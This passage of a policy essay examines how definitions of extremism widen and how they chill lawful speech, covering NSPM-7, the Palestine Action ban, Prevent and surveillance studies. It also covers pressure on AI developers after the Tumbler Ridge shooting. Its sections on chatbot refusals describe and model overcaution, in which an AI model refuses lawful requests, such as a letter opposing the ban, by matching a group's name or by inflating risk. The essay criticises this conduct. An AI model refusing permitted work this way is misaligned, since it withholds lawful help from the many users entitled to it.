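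President Trump's memorandum NSPM-7, which the White House published as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), is much broader. Trump signed it two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It begins with real attacks, including Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas. It then attributes the violence to organised campaigns under the banner of "anti-fascism" and lists their "common threads", including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", extreme positions on migration, race or gender, and hostility to people with "traditional American views" about the family, faith and morals.

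Millions of nonviolent Americans hold at least one of these views. Defenders of the memorandum can point out that the list appears in the introduction, that the orders that follow mostly concern federal crimes, and that agencies must carry them out "consistent with applicable law". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes the target as organised political violence.

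But one of the orders makes beliefs relevant again. It requires the attorney general to issue guidance identifying the "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" that violent organisations have in common, so that investigators know where to look. The introduction to NSPM-7 already gives them a list of motivations. A student who writes that capitalism causes poverty has committed no crime under NSPM-7, but the opinion could now help draw an investigator's attention.

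The same memorandum tells the attorney general to make sure that domestic terrorism priorities include politically motivated "trespass" and "civil disorder", which are far less serious than assassination. Investigators must also look at people and institutions that fund the principal offenders, but only those that are responsible for the crimes, sponsor them or otherwise aid and abet them. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that Trump has in effect added nonprofits and activists to his list of enemies within. That is a prediction about how officials will use the memorandum, whose limits will matter only if officials respect them.

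NSPM-7 also lets the attorney general recommend groups for designation as a "domestic terrorist organization". Congress has created a legal process for designating foreign terrorist organisations but not domestic ones. This is presumably why Morrison Foerster's *Presidential Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025) describes Trump's earlier order on Antifa as "purporting" to designate it. Even with no clear legal effect, the label can worry banks and AI developers, because they don't want to have to explain why they served a "terrorist organization".

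The Richmond analysts looked for danger among religious conservatives, while NSPM-7 focuses mainly on the left. Andrew Cuomo, a Democratic governor, used the "extremist" label against gun owners when he called the NRA "an extremist organization". An official who favours a broad definition should therefore expect opponents to use it once they take office.

### Palestine Action and its sympathisers

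Palestine Action is a British group that damages the premises of companies it links to Israel's military, especially the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. In June 2025 its activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary in the Labour government, banned the group under the Terrorism Act. The ban took effect on 5 July and put Palestine Action in the same legal category as al-Qaeda.

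The ban makes it a crime to belong to the group or to invite support for it. It is also a crime to express an opinion that supports the group while being reckless about whether this will encourage the audience to support it. Parliament added this offence to the Terrorism Act in 2019, under a Conservative government, so that prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a speaker had invited support.

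Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, challenged the ban, and in February 2026 the Divisional Court, a panel of High Court judges, ruled for her. The court rejected the claim that Palestine Action practised civil disobedience. Nobody disputed that some of the group's activities amounted to terrorism, but the court described these as very few and thought the ordinary criminal law could deal with them. It also found that Cooper had departed from her own policy by counting the practical advantages of a ban as a reason to impose it.

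Five judges reversed that decision in June. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) identifies three terrorist incidents, in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, all involving serious damage to property. The judges thought the group also posed a real risk of injury to people, and that its attacks were getting more serious. They gave the home secretary wide latitude to judge the future danger, and found that the Divisional Court had given her too little. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, described the result more critically, as a broad law that now comes with broad ministerial powers.

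The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal over the Palestine Action ban in early November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Her lawyers told the justices that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations supported the ban because activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, while a group of other Jewish organisations denied that Palestine Action had targeted Jews.

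The ban itself is a borderline example of creep. Parliament included property damage in the definition in 2000, so Cooper did not widen it, but she applied it to a group whose tools are mostly sledgehammers and paint. One could argue that three serious incidents are enough to justify the ban, or that the 382 less serious ones better represent the group.

The treatment of sympathisers is a much clearer example. Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026) gives a campaign group's count of about 4,200 arrests for showing support for Palestine Action, many of elderly people. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) records 3,867 arrests for terrorism-related activity in the year to June 2026, up 1,553 per cent from 234 the year before. The ban must account for most of the increase, because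 nothing else happened on that scale and the Home Office now lists Palestine Action arrests separately. Readers who don't know this will badly misunderstand the rise in terrorism arrests.

Both courts recognised that the ban would also affect people who broke no law. The Court of Appeal accepted that some would keep quiet about Gaza for fear that police might take their words as support for Palestine Action, and called this a "chilling effect". The court decided that the risk of further attacks outweighed this effect.

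### Prevent and people with no ideology

Prevent is Britain's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists. Since 2015, schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have had a legal duty to help, including by referring people their staff are worried about. Police officers assess each referral and may pass it to Channel, a panel of local agencies that can offer mentoring and other support. The person can refuse this support, and a referral does not create a criminal record.

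William Shawcross, whom the government had appointed to review the programme, accused it in February 2023 of a double standard. He said officials viewed the extreme right so broadly that they included mainstream right-wing commentary with no meaningful connection to terrorism. He said they concentrated on banned organisations when dealing with Islamism, and neglected non-violent groups whose ideas, he argued, contributed to terrorism. Amnesty International and other organisations had boycotted the review because of his earlier remarks about Islam.

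The first half of this charge describes how the meaning of extremism widens from acts to beliefs. Shawcross's remedy for the second half would widen it further, because officials would pay more attention to Islamists who do not commit or advocate violence. He may still have been right that the programme was inconsistent, but officials could make it consistent either by narrowing one half of the programme or by widening the other.

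The latest figures suggest that ideology is no longer the main reason for referrals. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, up 39 per cent and the most since records began. The referrals break down as follows:

| Concern | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No identified ideology | not given | 56% |
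| Extreme right-wing | 2,103 | 20% |
| Islamist | 860 | 8% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks | 818 | 8% |
| Several ideologies, none dominant | 353 | 3% |
| Incel (a misogynist subculture of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) | 95 | 1% |
| Left-wing | 32 | 0.3% |

Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36 per cent of the referrals, and 393 were for children aged ten or under. More than a third of the people referred had a recorded mental health condition or form of neurodiversity, most often autism.

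Channel took on 18 per cent of all referrals but, according to ASIS International, only 7 per cent of those with no identified ideology. This implies that it accepted about three in ten of the others. The people who run Channel therefore seem to consider the largest group, those with no identified ideology, among the least likely to need it. The Children's Commissioner for England examined 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 and found that officials had closed 79 per cent without taking them further.

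The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) defends the wide scope on the grounds that a programme that intervenes early has to consider people who might be drawn into terrorism, many of whom have no fixed ideology yet. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that Channel helps those it supports, but also that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which made inconsistent decisions between areas more likely. It called for the Home Office to agree a single view of the threshold.

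Ministers have resisted some proposals to widen the category further. An internal Home Office review, parts of which the think tank Policy Exchange published in January 2025, recommended that counter-extremism policy focus on many kinds of worrying behaviour, including misogyny and spreading conspiracy theories. The government said it did not accept the recommendation.

### Is creep inevitable?

A pessimist would argue that the category grows because of how officials are blamed. The term is vague, so an official can add a new kind of person without asking Parliament to change anything. There will be an inquiry if someone the official left out commits a massacre, but not if the official includes someone harmless, who may never find out. Officials who respond to these incentives will include every doubtful case, and next year's doubtful cases will be those just outside the wider category.

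Events after the Southport murders fit this account fairly well. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class in the town. Prevent had received three referrals about him and closed the case each time because officials saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. A review found that they had closed it too early, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*. From the attack to the following March, referrals to Prevent were 34 per cent higher than in the same period a year earlier. The Home Office said it could not directly attribute the rise to Southport, though it later suggested that greater public awareness after the attack might explain part of it.

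The share of referrals that Channel accepted rose from 11 to 18 per cent. One would expect it to have fallen if teachers were referring children merely to protect themselves. Either the new referrals were better founded than the old ones, or Channel's panels had also become more cautious.

The Southport attack is also the best argument against a narrow definition. Threats change, and a list of dangerous ideologies reflects past attacks. Officials insisted on finding an ideology and missed a teenager who was obsessed with violence and went on to kill three children. The narrow category may have led to their deaths, which is a serious harm however much one worries about the definition widening.

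This reply is a convincing argument for a programme that offers help, but a much weaker one for restricting speech. Rudakubana had no clear ideology, so a wider list of forbidden ideas would not have caught him either. Officials overlooked his interest in violence, which they could have acted on without deciding whether anybody's opinions were extremist. A developer that learns from Southport should watch more closely for users who seem to be planning an attack, but the case gives it no reason to refuse more requests for essays.

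Mistakes also differ in how many people they affect. A child referred under Prevent without good reason may have an unwelcome conversation with a police officer, and however serious the effect on the child, it is limited to one family. A developer that classifies a lawful opinion as extremist withholds help with it from everyone who uses the model.

The category can also narrow. Ministers dropped the counter-extremism bill when they could not define extremism, and the 2024 definition removed the test of vocal opposition. The FBI withdrew the Richmond memo, though only after a leak. In each case, outsiders could read the wording and object. A developer's internal list of extremist groups, or an unrecorded request to add a name to it, gets no such scrutiny.

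### When a developer borrows a government's list

Private organisations have good reasons to borrow official labels. A company has few experts on Sri Lankan separatism, and a government list saves it from choosing sides. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations cover groups that the US government has designated as terrorist, so American decisions help determine what a user in Beirut may praise on Facebook. The tech industry's shared database of terrorist material also began with a United Nations sanctions list.

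British institutions have less choice. Withers noted that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, added the 2024 definition to its guidance within weeks. The definition ministers use to decide which groups to fund now also guides charities that take no money from them. After the Palestine Action ban, universities had to reconcile a duty to protect lawful speech with a duty under Prevent to tackle "permissive environments", a position that Wonkhe's *The Palestine Action ban has been ruled unlawful* called impossible.

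Suppose a developer forbids "support for terrorist organisations" and has its classifier take those organisations' names from official lists. No developer is publicly known to have handled Palestine Action this way, but it would be easy to do. A woman in Leeds asks the chatbot to write a letter to her local newspaper arguing that the government should lift the ban on Palestine Action.

On 4 July 2025 the group is not yet on the list, and the model would help her argue against the coming ban. Once the group is added on 5 July, the classifier detects a banned organisation and a sympathetic tone in the same request, and the model refuses.

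The letter is probably still lawful, because someone can argue that the ban is disproportionate without supporting the group. Three High Court judges later ruled that the ban was disproportionate. If she also asks the model to write that the activists were right to attack the planes, the letter may become a crime in Britain, since it would express a supportive opinion to readers who might act on it. A filter that reacts to the group's name cannot distinguish between these two versions of the letter.

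The British ban doesn't apply to a user in Chicago who asks for the same letter, and the First Amendment would protect even the sentence about the planes. But the chatbot will refuse that user too unless the developer varies its filter by country. In that case, Britain's home secretary has affected what an American can get a chatbot to write about British politics, without any British official asking for it.

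In February 2026 the Divisional Court finds the ban unlawful but leaves it in force while the parties argue about an appeal, and in June the Court of Appeal upholds the ban. If the Supreme Court quashes it, Palestine Action will come off the official list, and a classifier that checks the list daily will allow the letter again. But the developer may also have trained the model itself on refusals that mention the group. The court's ruling would not change that training, and no law requires anyone to undo it.

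OpenAI's 2025 rule against content that praises or endorses extremist agendas that promote violence would give a better result here, because it depends on what the text says about the group. A letter about the ban endorses a change in the law, so the model could write it while warning her that praise for the break-ins might be a crime in Britain. Applying this rule takes more judgment than matching a name, and the model will sometimes get it wrong. The advantage of the list is that anyone can read it and challenge an entry in court, as Ammori did. She could not have challenged a developer's private decision that her group was extremist, and might never have learned of it.

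The woman in Leeds would have little legal basis for a complaint. The government banned an organisation under a statute, with Parliament's approval, and never raised her letter with the developer, which applied its own rules.

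## Chilling effects on readers, speakers and companies

The woman in Leeds asked for her letter about Palestine Action. Someone else might read about the arrests, decide the subject isn't worth the trouble, and never open the chatbot. That unwritten letter would go uncounted, because no filter blocked it and no official asked for anything.

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because they fear the consequences. The First Amendment Encyclopedia traces the legal doctrine to American cases about suspected communists. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), for example, the Supreme Court struck down loyalty oaths for Washington state employees. The oaths were so vague that a careful teacher could keep them only by avoiding many legal activities. Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as one in which government action indirectly deters a speaker from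 exercising First Amendment rights.

### Fear of a mistake and pressure to conform

Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gives the classic account of chilling effects, which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Speakers can't be sure how a judge will apply a vague law to borderline speech, and a trial is expensive even for people who win. Cautious speakers therefore avoid some lawful speech as well as the speech the law is meant to deter. Schauer argues that courts should draw rules that err towards protecting speech, because wrongly punishing a speaker is worse than wrongly letting one go.

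This account fits the woman in Leeds if she drops her letter because she can't tell whether arguing against the ban counts as supporting the group. It explains less well why people avoid things that nobody gets prosecuted for. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove widened the account to cover surveillance, which can make people worry about exposure or about officials labelling them as deviant.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney groups both versions as theories of deterrence and proposes a theory of social conformity instead. When people are unsure how to behave and think someone may be watching, they do what they believe others expect. They may therefore say what is acceptable rather than just stay silent. Penney's 2025 book, *Chilling Effects*, develops this theory into a framework for predicting when chilling will happen. In Citizen Lab's *Chilling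 Effects in the Digital Age* (2026), Penney describes the tendency to conform as "deeply ingrained in our psychology through evolutionary processes". That evolutionary claim would be very hard to test, but the narrower claim about conformity doesn't depend on it.

The two accounts have different implications for an AI developer. If people mainly fear legal mistakes, a precise public policy with examples should reassure them. But if they mainly fear looking like the wrong sort of person, a precise notice that staff read flagged conversations might increase that fear by reminding them that staff may be reading. Both fears probably play a part, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

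Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech* that people also say less when they fear violence from a speaker, so governments are not the only source of fear. A model that refuses to write threats against a mosque may therefore protect more speech than it prevents. That reasoning doesn't apply to refusing to write the student's essay about the ANC.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Schauer admitted that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", since there is no record of what people choose not to say. Researchers got an unusual opportunity to study those assumptions in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was carrying out mass surveillance of the internet. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might see what they read.

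*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared Wikipedia traffic before and after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. It used the terrorism keywords from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media to select 48 English articles, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "jihad". The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their average monthly views fell 19 per cent after the revelations, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

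A simple average can't separate a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a model to the monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after June 2013 + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the leaks, β₂ is the sudden jump or fall, and β₃ is the change in the trend. With all 48 articles included, β₂ was a fall of about 995,000 views, more than 30 per cent of the May total, and the trend did not change significantly. Penney then removed the article on Hamas, which had attracted enormous numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the immediate fall was smaller, at just under 25 per cent, but the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. The evidence for a lasting chill therefore depends on leaving out one article, which is a fragile basis for a claim about permanent effects,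 even though there was a good reason to leave it out.

All of English Wikipedia lost about 15 per cent of its views that June, so much of the fall had nothing to do with terrorism. Penney therefore compared the 30 or so most sensitive terrorism articles with articles about security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects such as *Breaking Bad*. In the version of the analysis that corrects for similarity between neighbouring months, views of the terrorism articles fell by 25 per cent. Views of the security articles fell by 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and views of the infrastructure articles fell by about 2 per cent.

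Penney also surveyed 415 people recruited online about the topics. When asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew that the government was monitoring people online, they gave an average answer of 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney took this as a sign of possible chilling, but the average is below the midpoint of 3, so the average respondent leaned slightly against avoiding the topic.

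### The government's statistician replies

The study became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine the study. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) found that 35 of the 48 articles had already reached their highest monthly total before May 2013. This is weaker evidence against the study than it sounds, because a single news story can give an article its peak in any month, and readership could still have fallen after June.

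Salzberg's objection about the Boston Marathon bombing is much better. The attack, in April 2013, led people to read articles such as "jihad" and "ammonium nitrate". Interest then faded, as it normally does, and in a model with only one possible turning point, some of that decline will show up as fear of the NSA. When Salzberg moved the turning point to April or May in the same model, he still found a significant reversal. He also found that people read these articles less in summer, and six of Penney's fifteen later months were in summer, compared with three of the seventeen earlier ones.

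Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, tested the rival dates by leaving out one month at a time and checking how well each model predicted it. The model with a break in June predicted better than those with breaks in March, April or May in 46 of 48 comparisons, and in every comparison for the 23 most sensitive articles. Removing "jihad" and "ammonium nitrate" did not change this. The test is good evidence against the claim that any month would fit equally well, but weaker evidence against the bombing as an explanation, because readers who came in April and lost interest by June would also produce a break in June.

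Salzberg also found that views between 2015 and 2018 had often returned to their earlier peak levels. Penney replied, correctly, that these figures included mobile phones while the original ones did not. But that difference also weakens Penney's own case. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that his study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. Some of the apparent long-term decline may simply come from people reading the same articles on their phones.

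In December 2019 the judge ruled that Wikimedia lacked standing because it had not shown that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. The courts did not resolve the questions about the statistics.

The revelations probably put some people off reading about terrorism for a while. Subtracting Wikipedia's general decline from the 25 per cent fall leaves ten percentage points, which is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect, though the bombing could account for part of it. The data can't show whether those readers found the same information elsewhere, or which countries they lived in.

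### Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) is an earlier, similar study of Google searches. Marthews and Tucker tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, which reports how popular a search is relative to others but not how many people made it. Independent raters scored each term for sensitivity. The list included the Homeland Security keywords and, according to Priceonomics, some 50 relatively neutral terms for comparison.

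Total American searches kept growing after June 2013, while searches that might interest the government fell slightly. Penney, citing a later version of the paper, puts the reduction at 5 per cent. According to one headline, Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this "a wild exaggeration" of a change that was "small but definite".

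Comparing several countries helps separate the effect of surveillance from that of a worldwide change in Google's service, which should show up everywhere. It doesn't help with the Boston bombing, which presumably affected Americans most. Oddly, users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. Users abroad had little reason to expect an American prosecution over such a search. If surveillance was the cause, embarrassment explains their behavior better than Schauer's fear of legal error.

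### Speaking up while someone watches

Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University studied people deciding whether to speak in front of others, which feels less private than reading. She started from the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep checking what the majority thinks and say less when they believe they are in the minority.

Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Stoycheff showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against ISIS. She reminded some that the government might be monitoring them. She also asked participants what they thought other Americans believed about the airstrikes and whether they considered surveillance justified. Stoycheff measured how likely they said they were to comment on the post, like it, share it or publish something similar.

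Among people who approved of surveillance, the reminder strengthened the spiral. They became more willing to speak if they thought most people agreed with them, and less willing if they didn't. The pattern was weaker among people who tolerated surveillance and absent among those who opposed it. So the people who trusted the government most adjusted their speech most. This fits Penney's conformity theory quite well. Fear of prosecution does not easily explain it, since the participants had no reason to think that an opinion about airstrikes was illegal.

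The experiment has an advantage over the Wikipedia study because Stoycheff controlled who saw the reminder and no bombing could affect the results. But its 255 participants formed small groups once divided by attitude, and Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse* reports that they only predicted what they would do, which people often get wrong. Ordinary social caution can also make people less willing to speak. In a Pew Research Center survey about the Snowden story, people who thought their online friends disagreed with them were less willing to discuss it, both online and in person, even though no experimenter had told them the government was watching.

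People report much larger effects when asked directly. In a 2017 survey reported in Wikimedia Foundation slides, 78 per cent of American internet users said that government surveillance chilled their online speech. If four in five people had changed their behaviour much, the effect on Google would surely have been larger than 5 per cent. Solove has warned that accepting people's own word would let anyone establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but he also thought that demanding hard evidence was impractical. This leaves courts without an easy test, and the Supreme Court has mostly responded by refusing to treat a "subjective chill" as an injury.

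### Prevent in classrooms and on campuses

Britain's Prevent programme is more directly about extremism, and the person watching is a teacher the pupil sees every day. Schools have a duty to refer pupils who cause concern, so a fourteen-year-old who wants to argue about Gaza might reasonably wonder whether doing so will lead to a referral.

Busher, Choudhury, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *What the Prevent duty means for schools and colleges in England*, interviewed 70 education professionals at 14 schools and colleges and surveyed 225 more. They found little support for the idea that the duty had stopped discussion in class, and some staff thought it had led to more. But many of the same people worried that it stigmatised Muslim pupils.

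For *Islam and Muslims on UK University Campuses*, Guest, Scott-Baumann, Cheruvallil-Contractor and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,022 students and held interviews and focus groups. They concluded that Prevent encouraged Muslim students to censor themselves to avoid suspicion, and discouraged people from studying or teaching about Islam. Amnesty International's *This Is the Thought Police* (2023) also concluded that Prevent chills expression, based on interviews with people it had affected. Amnesty opposes the programme and looked for people with something to report, so its interviews can show how a referral silences someone, but not how often this happens.

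These findings conflict less than they seem to. A teacher can observe whether a discussion took place but not what a pupil decided to leave out. Suppose a class of thirty has three Muslim pupils, and two of them stop giving their opinions on foreign policy. If the other twenty-eight argue for an hour, the teacher can truthfully report a lively debate. Teachers also have some reason to believe they are carrying out a legal duty well. The age groups and settings differ too. Schools can build discussion into lessons, whereas much political argument at a university happens in student societies, with no teacher to encourage it.

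Students can also be wrong, since some will have heard alarming stories about Prevent and will overestimate the chance of a referral. That would be a reason to explain the programme better, but their silence is just as real if the fear is exaggerated. The research lacks a comparison because schools across England took on the duty at the same time, and nobody had measured how freely Muslim pupils spoke beforehand. A study that privately questioned the teacher and pupils of the same class would still help a lot.

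### People who talk to chatbots

There is very little evidence, even from 2025 and 2026, on whether chatbot users censor themselves because they expect to be monitored or reported to the police. The older studies suggest that some will, but they don't give a useful estimate of how many.

The chilling effect may be stronger on chatbot users than on Wikipedia readers. Opening the Wikipedia article on car bombs reveals an interest in the subject, but someone who asks a chatbot about them usually has an account, writes in full sentences and often explains why they want to know. OpenAI also says publicly that staff may review flagged conversations and that it notifies the police in some cases. But people still tell chatbots intimate things, and research on the "privacy paradox" has repeatedly found that people who say they worry about privacy do little to protect it.

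A developer could fairly easily test whether a policy on reporting users deters lawful questions about terrorism. It could count such questions before and after it announces the policy, and compare them with questions about an unrelated subject such as earthquakes. It would have to choose the date with care, because companies tend to announce these policies after an attack, as interest in the attack is fading. A drop in questions could then reflect fading interest rather than the policy, the same problem Penney had with the Boston Marathon bombing. A better design would show a random half of users a reminder that staff may review flagged conversations, then compare what the two halves ask about. Only developers hold the data for this, and they may not want to learn that their safety notices deter legitimate users such as historians.

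### Why companies refuse too much

A company may suppress lawful speech for financial reasons, even though it doesn't feel watched the way a student does. This is the collateral censorship that worried the Supreme Court in the case of the Los Angeles bookseller. Felix Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) contrasts intermediaries with authors, who want their work published and will accept some risk for it. Jack Balkin's *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014) adds that governments have noticed this difference and increasingly pressure the companies that carry speech, because they are fewer and easier to reach than the speakers.

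A developer can stand to lose far more from a harmful answer than it earns by answering. Suppose, hypothetically, that it earns one cent from each lawful answer to a request for an essay defending political violence. Very occasionally, someone uses such an essay to recruit for a violent group, and the company then has a 1 per cent chance of facing $5 million in fines, legal costs and lost contracts. The expected penalty for a harmful answer is therefore $50,000.

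Let p be the share of requests that lead to harm, g the gain from a lawful answer and L the expected penalty for a harmful one. Answering pays only if (1 − p) × g is greater than p × L, which means that the company should refuse once

p > g / (g + L)

With these numbers, the company expects to lose money by answering if more than about one request in five million leads to harm. If it receives ten million requests and expects four of them to lead to harm, answering would earn it about $100,000, against an expected loss of $200,000. So it refuses them all, and 9,999,996 people with lawful purposes don't get the essay they asked for.

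Suppose that each lawful essay is worth ten cents to the person who asked for it, and that $50,000 is also a fair measure of the damage a harmful one does. Refusing prevents $200,000 of damage but costs users about $1 million, so it makes sense for the company but leaves everyone else worse off overall. Someone who counted the users' benefit as well as the company's would keep answering until about one request in 455,000 led to harm, which is eleven times the rate at which the company would start refusing.

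An official can change the threshold for refusal without mentioning essays. If a hint about an investigation raises the chance of the penalty from 1 to 10 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $500,000, and the company should refuse if even one request in fifty million is harmful. No developer can measure risks that small. Even to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below the earlier threshold of one in five million, the company would have to follow up about fifteen million answers and find that none led to harm. In practice it will guess, and a nervous company will overestimate the risk.

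Developers have reason not to refuse everything, because a user who gets a refusal may leave. If each refusal carries a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 in subscription fees, answering is worth 21 cents instead of one, and the level of risk above which the company refuses rises to about one in 240,000. Competition protects popular requests better than unusual ones. It does little if the same official has contacted every large developer, or if the model writes a weaker essay and the user doesn't notice. Better filters help more reliably. If a classifier could pick out one million of the ten million requests that were certain to include the four dangerous ones, the company could answer the other nine million.

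The student gets most of the value from the essay and the developer bears most of the risk, whether the law treats the developer as an intermediary or, because its own model writes the essay, as the author. A legislature could correct part of this by shielding developers from liability for lawful answers. That would remove the risk of fines and lawsuits, but officials could still threaten a developer's contracts, since they need no liability law to do so.

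## Government pressure on AI developers: the known cases

In February 2026, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change how it reports dangerous users to the police, and said they would legislate if it didn't. The case concerns mass violence more than ideology, but it has the fullest public record, because the ministers talked to reporters and OpenAI answered in writing.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

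On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

On 21 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June. An automated system had flagged her messages, which included references to gun violence, and employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Staff decided that the messages did not meet this threshold, so they did not report the account.

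Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, where they met him and the ministers for justice, public safety and culture on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that he was disappointed not to have heard about any substantial new safety measures. The next day the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the ministers expected changes, and that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes". Osman (2026) reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* that the government was already drafting bills on privacy and online harms that could include a rule requiring such changes.

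Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied by letter on 26 February with four commitments:

- OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts to keep strengthening its criteria for reporting users to the police. This work would also cover how open the company is about its reports.
- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked.
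- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to helplines in their own country or region when it knew where they were.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

OpenAI made the most important change before the ministers got involved. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, so that staff could report a user who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The ministers therefore didn't bring about the looser threshold, but they did bring about the points of contact. They probably influenced the other promises too, since O'Leary told them that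 OpenAI had heard their message "loud and clear".

On 27 February, Solomon said the letter lacked a detailed plan and that all options remained open, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Altman told him this work had already begun, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the company's new protocols.

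Asking OpenAI for the recheck was sensible, because the company had apparently not applied its looser criteria to accounts it had already closed. If it had, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before the shooting.

### The bill that followed

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. The bill covers AI chatbots as well as social media. The version on the Parliament of Canada website would not require anyone to report a user to the police, but a chatbot's operator would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify them. The operator would also have to disclose how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service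 staffed by people.

The words "if any" mean that an operator could comply without having a reporting policy, so OpenAI's letter to a minister goes further on police reporting than the law the ministers proposed. British Columbia wanted a stricter law. Its premier, David Eby, had called for a national threshold at which every AI company must report, with penalties for those that don't. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

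The bill also affects what chatbots may write. Operators would have to take adequate measures against the risk that a chatbot communicates "harmful content", which includes terrorism and violent extremism. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) notes that the definition is broader than in an earlier bill, which focused on incitement, and now covers recruitment, training, facilitation and financing. Penalties could reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. The bill says social media operators need not adopt measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression, but the matching section on chatbots does not include this limit. The Commission would have to consider freedom of expression when it writes guidelines, which gives some protection. An explicit limit like the one for social media would give more reassurance to a developer deciding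 whether to risk a fine or refuse to help a student with an essay on the ANC.

*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that by 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Critics of the bill already worry that large fines will push social media companies into censorship by proxy, and they have at least as much reason to worry about chatbots.

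### Lawsuits and reporting figures

British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Brenna Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Survivors and victims' families have also sued. In the spring, Altman had written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

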